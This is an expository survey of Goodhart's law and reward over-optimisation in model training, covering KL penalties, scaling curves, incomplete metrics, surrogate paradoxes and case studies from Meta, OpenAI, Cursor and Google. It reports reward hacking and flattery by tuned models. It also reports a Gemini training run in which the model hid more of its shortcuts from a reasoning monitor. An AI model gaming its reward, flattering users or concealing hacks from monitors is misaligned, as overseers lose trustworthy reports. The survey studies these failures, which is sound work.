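Heavy tails aren't necessary either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a normally distributed goal and an error that affects only mediocre candidates, those with goal values between −1 and 1. For them the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for everyone else it is zero. About one candidate in a billion truly deserves a score of 6, while mediocre candidates with lucky errors reach it far more often. However hard the company selects, the expected goal stays below 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the winners increasingly come from the top of the mediocre range, so it should be 1.)

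Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case where a lighter tail makes things worse. In it, the goal can't go below zero, and large errors tend to accompany low goal values. Under strong selection, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 when b = 3 and by 16 when b = 5. This happens because, with a lighter tail, a huge error is only likely when the goal value is extremely low, so selecting for huge errors favours candidates with very low goal values. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that the effect of selection depends on which outcomes the large errors go with, as well as on how heavy the tail is.

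### When a KL penalty fails

Teams use a KL penalty in the hope that a model which stays close to its starting point can't do much harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. Their argument has three premises:

1. The reward is the true value of a reply plus an error.
2. The error is heavy-tailed enough to make the starting model's rewards heavy-tailed too, while the true value is light-tailed.
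3. The only restraint on the tuned model is its KL divergence from the starting model.

So for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some tuned model reaches the target within the limit but is no more valuable than the starting model. The proof doesn't require error and value to be independent.

Tuning can raise the average reward by leaving nearly every reply alone and making a few extremely overrated ones slightly more common. Suppose the starting model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, and tuning raises this probability to 10/t. The average reward then rises by at least 10, whatever t is. The table compares how much the model must change here and with an exponential tail, where the starting probability is e^(−t).

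| Threshold t | Share of tuned replies above t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the same gain in reward requires less KL divergence as the chosen replies get more extreme, whereas with the exponential tail it still requires about 10 nats, so the penalty continues to discourage extreme replies.

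Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit.

The failure result proves only that a bad model exists. Training may not produce it, because a one-in-a-billion reply will seldom come up during reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty. They think failure is more likely when a team holds KL divergence at a fixed target, because the model can then raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme.

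They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but consistent with light tails. They also searched for overrated strings, but using the best one they found in 1% of replies would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and almost no reward. Any search can cover only a tiny part of the possible strings, so a few very overrated ones may still exist.

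Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed, so they made one heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. They used these scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, then scored the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept climbing.

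With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, the judge's scores rose and mostly levelled off. Rényi divergence increases far more than KL divergence when tuning multiplies a rare reply's probability by a huge factor. In the power-law example above, its order-2 version rises from 11.5 to 16.1 nats as KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.002. But it is never smaller than KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues gave both penalties the same weight, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty overall.

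Raising scores to a power doesn't change which of two replies scores higher, so a company that just picked the top-scoring reply would make the same choice either way. The damage came from averaging the scores, which lets a few enormous values dominate training. Capping the reward would prevent that, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can be a mistake when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

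### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how performance on the goal changes as optimisation pressure rises. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose "gold" scores represented the goal. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used them as proxies.

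The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n, in which the model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the usual formula for KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

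best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-n does best at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 replies, for a gain of 1.25. At d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

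Independent normal noise would produce the rise in the gold score, since the largest of n normal draws grows roughly with the square root of log n, but it can't make the score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, as the replies move away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models and suggest that the errors depend on the true value. These explanations are compatible, because a proxy outside its training range probably makes systematic errors rather than random ones. Version 12 of Meta's chat characters may be a real-world example of this.

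Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. The size of the model being tuned made little difference to when the gold score peaked. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

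Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods without a reward model, such as DPO, though a quadratic in d fits about as well. Correcting for the length of replies didn't solve the problem.

In both of those studies, a model supplied the "true" score. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. As n rose to 1,024, best-of-n typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, while the proxy score kept rising. This is stronger evidence because the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on a reward model. The distribution of proxy scores also varied a lot between prompts, so a single setting for all prompts will be too cautious for some and too aggressive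 for others.

The main revision concerns how much pressure a given amount of data can support, a relationship that Gao and colleagues couldn't describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the KL budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. So the most that selection can achieve is to find the best of those 2M, and for normally distributed quality that grows with the square root of log M. A larger K can't add information that the comparisons never contained.

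Under these bounds, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 1.2 to 2.3 extra nats of KL divergence, which is a poor return for a company that pays people to make the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the comparisons were noisy. The results therefore support very slow growth much more strongly than they support the square root. The researchers used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, and did not use human judges or actually train the tuned model.

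Other researchers have tried to make the proxy safer to optimise, so that the tuned model can move further from its starting point. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model not to overrate unfamiliar replies, and tuning against it worked better without a KL penalty than with one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering each update towards regions where the proxy is accurate, on the grounds that a KL penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

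## Omitted goals, broken causes and people who respond to the metric

Collecting more ratings reduces the noise in a metric, but even a metric with no noise can fail. It may leave out part of the goal, or predict the goal without influencing it. People may also change their behaviour once a company starts to act on the metric.

### Goals the metric leaves out

Suppose a delivery company wants its assistant's replies to be friendly (a) and to explain the customer's options (c). Replies have limited room, so a + c can't exceed 10. The company's utility, meaning how much it values the result, is ln a + ln c, so each extra unit of either quality is worth less than the one before. The metric measures only a.

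| Stage | a (the metric) | c | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| All the room used | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| Two units taken from c | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Three units taken from c | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Almost nothing left of c | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first there is unused room, so the replies can become friendlier without taking anything away from the explanation, and they improve. Beyond (6, 4), any added friendliness reduces the explanation. By (8, 2), the metric has doubled, but the replies are no better than they were at the start.

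Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that every incomplete metric leads to such a loss under certain conditions. Their model has any number of attributes that people value, and the metric covers only some of them. The conditions are:

1. Utility rises with every attribute, and the metric rises with every attribute it covers.
2. All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so sooner or later one can rise only if another falls.
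3. Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this.
4. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
5. The optimiser continues until the metric is as high as it can go, or grows without limit.

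Optimisation will then push utility to or below any level you name, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever method the optimiser uses. The third condition is also necessary, because without it at least one incomplete metric can be maximised without this loss.

In the example, dropping any one of these assumptions can prevent the loss:

| Assumption dropped | New set-up | Final state | Utility, start to end |
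|---|---|---|---|
| Low floor | c can't fall below 3 | (7, 3) | 2.77 to 3.04 |
| Shared limit | a can reach 6 and c can reach 4, independently | (6, 4) | 2.77 to 3.18 |
| Diminishing returns | utility is a + c | (10, 0) | 8 to 10 |
| Optimising to the end | the company stops when the room runs out | (6, 4) | 2.77 to 3.18 |

Dropping diminishing returns is the least reliable of these. If utility were a + 2c, it would rise from 12 to 14 and then fall to 10, because the metric happens to omit the more valuable quality.

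Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the metric is a real gain. This is hard because a company would need to know everything it had left out. The other is to keep changing the metric. At (6, 4), an extra unit of c adds about 1/4 to utility and an extra unit of a adds about 1/6, so the company should switch to a metric that counts c. If it stops the optimiser at (5, 5), it gets the highest possible utility, 3.22. But this works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If the optimiser might destroy a lot of c for a tiny gain in a, the company should leave it switched off.

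The theorem doesn't predict how soon the loss begins, or whether ordinary training goes far enough to cause it. The speech model became monotonous when its reward had no term for intonation, which may be a real case of an omitted goal.

### Why the fall begins at a limit

In the example, utility began to fall soon after the optimiser reached its limits. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why limits matter in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that situation. The possible sets of frequencies form a region with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it.

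Suppose two frequencies, x and y, fully describe an assistant's behaviour and can't total more than 10. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y.

| Point (x, y) | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| (6, 4) | 16 | 14 |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 10 |

From (2, 2), the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of x for every unit of y. This also raises the true reward, because the two rewards' directions are about 37° apart, and an unconstrained step in the proxy's direction raises the true reward whenever that angle is below 90°. At (6, 4) the path reaches the limit and has to turn. From there, each extra unit of x requires giving up a unit of y, which raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

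When the path hits a limit, the true reward falls only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the limit, which is 18° in this example. A proxy closer to the goal is therefore safer. As optimisation continues, the path runs into more limits and the proxy rises more slowly, so a fall becomes more likely.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids, random networks and a cliff edge. They built proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. That share depends on their mix of worlds and proxies, so it can't be used to estimate how often products will fail.

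They also derive a rule for when to stop. A team should stop before the first step for which

(rise in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × |R|

θ is the largest angle the team thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and |R| is the length of the proxy's direction, which is √5, or about 2.24, in the example. With θ = 37°, the threshold is 1.34. The first stretch of the path raises the proxy by 2.24 per unit of distance, so it is safe. The second raises it by only 0.71, so the team should stop at (6, 4), just before the true reward falls.

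In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The median loss was close to zero in the random networks and above 40% in the cliff worlds. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

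No company can calculate these frequencies for a large language model, and few could estimate θ, although Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments to do so. Still, the rule suggests that when a large change in a model's behaviour raises the metric only slightly, further gains are more likely to be harmful.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe however anyone optimises them. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

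"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that proxies are rarely unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Suppose the proxy gives more weight to x than to y, and the true reward gives more weight to y. Unless x or y is at its limit, adding a unit of x and removing a unit of y raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A similar change exists whenever the two rewards increase in different directions. Restricting the choice to policies with nearly the highest proxy score doesn't help, because that set also includes small variations.

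The proof covers only simplified worlds with finitely many situations and actions. But training can vary a language model's probabilities continuously, so there is little reason to expect language models to be an exception.

If the list of policies is finite, there exists an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the proof by adding a minor condition, that the policies' frequencies mustn't all lie on one line. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen.

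If a company is choosing among five versions of an assistant, some safe metric exists for that choice because the list is finite, but click rate or star rating may not be safe.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition is "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. Their definition counts harmless disagreements, such as an excellent policy that the proxy underrates and that training would probably never find. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Their result does rule out relying on the metric alone for safety, so a team also has to limit which policies are available or how hard it optimises.

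### Metrics that predict the goal without controlling it

So far the metric has at least counted something the company wanted. But a metric can also be a good predictor of the goal and a useless or harmful thing to raise. Suppose the delivery company notices that customers whose problems it has solved usually say thank you, and tunes its assistant to get more thanks. The figures are invented:

| Version | Chats ending in thanks | Problems solved | Solved, among chats with thanks | Solved, among other chats |
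|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| Fishes for thanks | 89% | 60% | 64% | 27% |
| Apologises warmly instead of investigating | 80% | 45% | 54% | 10% |

In every version, thanks are a sign that the problem was solved, but one way of getting more thanks solves no extra problems and the other solves fewer. The goodbyes of Meta's assistant, which was trained on heart reactions, are a similar case.

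Manheim and Garrabrant call it metric manipulation when someone changes the metric and nothing else, as in the second row. A company can also intervene on a step between the goal and the metric. If solving customers' problems puts them in a good mood, and a good mood leads to high ratings, a free dessert can raise ratings without solving the problem. Acting on a shared cause of the metric and the goal is less risky. Accurate order data might improve both ratings and solutions. But once every chat has accurate data, the remaining differences in ratings will be less useful for telling which problems were solved.

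Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often use a quick measurement, called a surrogate, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. For example, irregular heartbeats predicted deaths from heart disease, and some drugs made those heartbeats less frequent. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial that tested two of these drugs on 755 people who had had heart attacks and gave 743 others a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of 10 months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs.

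Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which defined the term, shows that it can happen even when the surrogate really does cause the outcome. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an invented example about heart drugs. Here it is in percentage points, taking survival as the outcome:

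| Patients | Drug's effect on suppressing irregular beats | Effect of suppression on survival | Drug's effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30%) | −19 | +98 | −18.6 |
| Group B (70%) | +97 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Everyone | +62 | +30 | −4.9 |

The drug suppresses irregular beats in group B, where this hardly affects survival, and makes suppression less likely in group A, where survival depends on it. Both averages look good, but the drug kills more people than it saves.

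Randomising the treatment doesn't solve this. A randomised trial would correctly measure the 62-point effect on the surrogate, just as an A/B test does a rise in ratings, but neither would show whether the improvement went to the people who needed it. An update to the delivery assistant could raise ratings by pleasing the many customers with trivial questions, even if it failed the few with serious problems.

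Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways the surrogate paradox can arise. The treatment may do harm through a route that bypasses the surrogate, something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others.

Yin and colleagues show that the paradox cannot occur if the drug affects survival only through the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on survival is large enough. In the example, that effect would have to exceed about 37 points, but it is only 30.

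*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together are sufficient without that assumption. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must raise the surrogate across its whole range, and treated people must do better than untreated people with the same value of the surrogate. In the thank-you example, both new versions meet the first two conditions but fail the third. When people said thanks, their problem had been solved 86% of the time with the original version, but only 64% or 54% of the time with the new ones.

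The company could check that last condition by taking some chats with thanks and some without from each version, and having staff find out whether the problems were solved. This requires measuring some outcomes, but it costs far less than measuring all of them.

### People who respond to the metric

A metric can also stop working because other people stand to gain from it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The tuned model can find this kind of loophole, as Cursor's coding agent did with its broken tool calls. Customers, advertisers and anyone else whose income or convenience depends on a score can find one too.

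Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model this mathematically in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*. A statistician trains a predictor on unmanipulated data, and people later alter their own data, at a known cost, to get a more favorable prediction.

For example, suppose the delivery company scores refund claims by multiplying the severity of the complaint by a weight w. Customers work this out and exaggerate the severity by m. This raises their score by wm but takes effort they value at m²/2, so they gain most by choosing m = w, which means they exaggerate more when the company gives severity more weight. Every score then rises by w², which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 and 1 for a weight of 1.

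Ridge regression, a common safeguard against overfitting, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the scores are also inflated by a squared weight. Hennessy and Goodhart find that with quadratic costs of this kind, the bias from manipulation is proportional to the ridge penalty.

Their remedy is to anticipate the response during training. For each candidate set of weights, the statistician calculates how people would alter their data and judges the weights on the altered data. In the refund example, the correction is to subtract w² from every score. But this works only if the company knows how hard it is for people to exaggerate, and if everyone responds in the same way. If half of the customers are honest, the honest half lose points for the others' exaggeration.

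People may change their behavior in response to a prediction even if they aren't trying to influence it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

Suppose the delivery company forecasts the share of late deliveries, f, and hires extra couriers accordingly, so the actual share is 30% − 0.5f. It begins with a forecast of 30%, and 15% of deliveries are late. It retrains its model on this result and forecasts 15%, so it hires fewer couriers and 22.5% are late. The next forecasts are 22.5% and 18.75%, and later ones settle at 20%, where the forecast and the result agree. If the actual share were 30% − 1.2f, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, and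 the forecasts would never settle.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of success. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data it brings about, as the 20% forecast is. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once people had responded to it. In the delivery example, judged by squared error on each delivery, the optimal forecast is 27.5%. This forecast is too high, since only about 16% of deliveries are then late, but its average error is lower than the stable forecast's (0.149 compared with 0.160) because rarer events are easier to predict. It also gives customers a better service, although neither kind of success requires that.

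Retraining until the data agree with the model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where this kind of retraining ends at the model with the highest possible error. A model can also look accurate because it has changed how people behave. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the actual outcomes.

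Meta and Cursor both retrain their models on the behaviour of people using the previous version. If a chat character predicts that someone wants romantic role-play and steers the conversation there, many of the person's replies will be romantic. The next round of training will count those replies as evidence that the prediction was right, even if the person would have preferred to talk about football.

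## What the five cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards worked

All five projects ran into trouble while the metric they were optimising looked fine. They differed in how hard they optimised it and in whether anyone was measuring something else at the time.

| | AfterLearnER | Facebook ad text | Meta's chat characters | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
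| Intended outcome | Clearer speech, a better Doom player and others | Purchases | Entertainment, social connection, well-being | Correct, helpful and safe answers | Good code |
| Metric | Word error rate, kills per death and others | Click rate | Breadth and depth of engagement | Votes, choices between replies, patterns of use | Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Stand-in during training | None | Reward model trained on click rates | Reward models trained mainly on annotators' choices | Several rewards, one based on votes | Reward calculated from users' reactions |
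| Strength of optimisation | Mostly low: 2 to 1,024 numbers | High: reinforcement learning | High: reinforcement learning, repeated about monthly | Probably high, but unpublished | High: all the weights, up to every five hours |
| What went wrong | Some long searches overfitted | Irrelevant or repetitive ads | Version 12 scored well on user traffic but didn't raise engagement | Flattery | Broken tool calls, then questions instead of edits |
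| Who noticed | Researchers, using test examples | Researchers, before the live test | Meta, in an A/B test | Some testers, then users | Cursor's staff, by monitoring |
| How long it took | Within the experiment | Before launch | Seven days | Two days after full release | Unpublished |

### Which mechanism explains each failure

The overfitting in AfterLearnER looks regressional, because a search that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to keep lucky ones. But Videau and colleagues found that results improved again in their longest searches, so lucky scores can't be the whole explanation.

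The bad Facebook ads were probably an extremal failure. Advertisers had written the training ads for their own products, so nearly all of them were presumably relevant, and the reward model had little chance to learn that irrelevant ads get fewer clicks. Without click rates for the bad ads, though, nobody can rule out that some would have attracted clicks anyway, in which case the fault would lie with the metric rather than the reward model's prediction of it.

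Version 12 of the chat characters also looks extremal. The measured fall in depth was only just outside the margin of error, so the true change may have been close to zero. Even no change would be a poor result for a version that won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic. Ordinary noise in the reward model would have made the gain smaller than predicted, but wouldn't usually have removed it completely.

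ChatGPT's flattery fits two descriptions. Votes leave out part of the goal, such as candour, and flattery can also raise votes without making the answer more useful, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call a causal failure. OpenAI also suspects that the new rewards weakened an older one. Only an experiment that removed one change at a time could show how much each factor contributed.

The evidence is clearest for Cursor, because its staff found the faulty rules and changed them. One rule discarded broken tool calls, which let the model avoid penalties. Another based the reward on edits, so it left out requests the model hadn't dealt with. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of loophole as adversarial, although a model can learn to use one in training without having any goal of its own.

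### What the A/B tests caught

An A/B test can show that a stand-in has stopped tracking the metric, as one did with version 12, but it can't show that the metric has stopped tracking the goal. To detect that second problem, OpenAI needed testers and public complaints, Cursor needed a count of how often its agent made edits, and the Meta team that trained an assistant to earn heart reactions needed to read the replies.

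The cases are few, and they include only the failures that somebody looked for and published. Nobody has reported that clicks stopped tracking purchases for Meta's ad writer, but its live test didn't measure purchases. The speech experiment had no listening test, and the tests of chat characters didn't measure well-being. So the lack of a known metric failure in these three projects is weak evidence that their metrics were sound.

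### Limits on movement, caps and second opinions

Meta used a KL penalty for both the ad writer and the chat characters, and both still went wrong. The penalty may have delayed the problems, but neither project reports a comparison without it. In the chat characters' GRPO training, according to Nie and colleagues, the reference model is a moving average of the starting model and later saved copies, so it follows the model as it changes. The penalty therefore slows that change but doesn't limit how far it can go.

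The evidence that the cap on reward-model win rates worked is even weaker. Versions after 12 did better, but by then Meta had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data, so the cap may not have caused the improvement.

Requiring two reward models to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each one wrongly approves 30% of bad versions. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of bad versions get past both. If the second repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, 24% get past both, which is little better than the 30% that get past one. Meta's two reward models for chat were trained on the same comparisons, so their mistakes were probably far from independent. Scoring version 12 on a second set of conversations, the internal traffic, gave a better warning, because it lost to the old version there more often than it won.

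Jiang and colleagues chose among saved copies of the ad writer using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgments. The chosen copy raised click rates in the live test. This is a better result, but it doesn't show whether the second model or the human judgments were responsible.

A noisy test can also keep teams from noticing that a reward model is poor. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. When they tested against one randomly picked annotator's choice, a trained reward model and an untrained one both scored 59.0%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model scored 70.9% and the untrained one 66.8%. A team with only one annotator per pair could have concluded that training had achieved nothing.

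### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a second quantity that a team watches for signs of harm but doesn't try to maximise. Cursor's editing rate is the best example among the five cases. It exposed a fault that was raising the reward, and it took very little effort to measure.

Nie and colleagues tracked a dozen such quantities across all 15 versions of the chat model. One was the rate of false refusals, where the model declines a harmless request. This rate rose above 30% on internal traffic in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20%. On user traffic, it fell from over 20% to under 5%.

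It isn't always clear whether a metric should rise or fall. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. But a model learning to flatter people would probably show the same rise. To tell whether that had happened, someone would have to check whether the model also replied positively to bad ideas.

Before training, the team also checks the data for shortcuts the model could learn. It compares how often a feature, such as an emoji or a stock phrase, appears in the replies annotators preferred and in those they rejected. A similar check might have prevented the unwanted goodbyes from the assistant trained on hearts, but only if someone had thought to count "bye".

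A guardrail metric can stop working once it influences training. Cursor reasonably changed its reward to stabilise the editing rate. But if the rate now affects the reward, a model could keep the rate up by making trivial edits, and Cursor would need another measurement to detect that.

Google has reported direct evidence of this problem. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, can reveal that it is taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts reached this reasoning by mistake. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves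 rose by 26%.

### Choosing a metric from past tests

Companies that run many A/B tests can use past tests to work out how far to trust a quick metric. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) does this for a group of tests at Netflix that measure clicks and plays. Plays matter more to the programme but are harder to influence. About 60% of the versions tested had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with about 25% for plays.

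The formula by Tripuraneni and colleagues shows that the best metric depends on the size of the experiment. Chou builds on this by mixing the two metrics in proportions that change with the size:

score = a × (effect on clicks) + (1 − a) × (effect on plays)

Netflix would launch a version if its score was significantly above zero. To find a, the method goes like this:

1. Collect the measured effects from past tests. Chou had 15 tests with 50 versions between them.
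2. Estimate how the true effects on clicks and plays vary together. If one group happens to contain more keen viewers, both measured effects rise by chance, and the two metrics look more closely related than they are. To avoid this, Chou splits each test's users at random into two halves, then compares the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other.
3. Calculate the weights for a new test with n users per group.

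The weights are proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects across past tests, and Ω contains the same quantities for individual users, the source of the noise. Γ measures how strongly the true effect on each metric varies with the true effect on plays. z is the cut-off for significance, for example 1.645. As n grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to plays.

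For the Netflix tests, this gives:

| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Chou calculates that, at every size in the data, the mixture would produce a larger expected gain in plays than either metric alone, and clicks alone would produce a larger one than plays alone. The result for clicks is a good argument for using a proxy when the better metric is very noisy.

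But relying only on the proxy gets riskier as tests get larger. In one of Chou's simulations, the true effects on the proxy and on the better metric have a correlation of 0.8. A team that looked only at the proxy would launch a change that does nothing for the better metric about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group, and about 45% of the time with 20,000. The rate rises because the larger test detects smaller movements in the proxy that are unrelated to the goal.

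Netflix measures plays in the same test as clicks, so Chou's method doesn't predict results far in the future. A company that wanted to predict results a year later would have to replace plays with results from year-long experiments, and few companies have enough of those. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are short-term metrics in the mixture. The paper draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

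The alternative is to learn the link from ordinary user records, which are abundant. Meta's researchers chose heart reactions this way. The experts at the workshop trusted such links less than those learned from experiments. People with more free time, for instance, may do more of everything both now and later. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

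Both approaches assume that a new change will work the same way as the old ones. One workshop participant gave an example of how this assumption can fail. Suppose past tests show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could then send everybody a notification every 7 days, which would raise 7-day activity without doing much for 60-day activity.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) formally states the usual assumption that, once you know the short-term results, knowing which version a person received does not help predict the long-term outcome. A flattering chatbot could easily violate this assumption. Two versions might get the same votes in the first week, one through good advice and the other through praise, and leave their users in very different situations a year later. The assumption is also harder to justify for any change that stays in place after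 the test, as most model updates do.

### Longer tests

Most experts at the workshop thought that a change rarely looks good in a short test and bad in a long one, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. They also list some exceptions:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
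|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

Each of these changes affected the quality of what people received, and so does an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users. The 95% figure is therefore less reassuring for chatbots than it sounds. It also comes from a streaming service and covers only two months, whereas Facebook's reversal took between one month and two years to appear.

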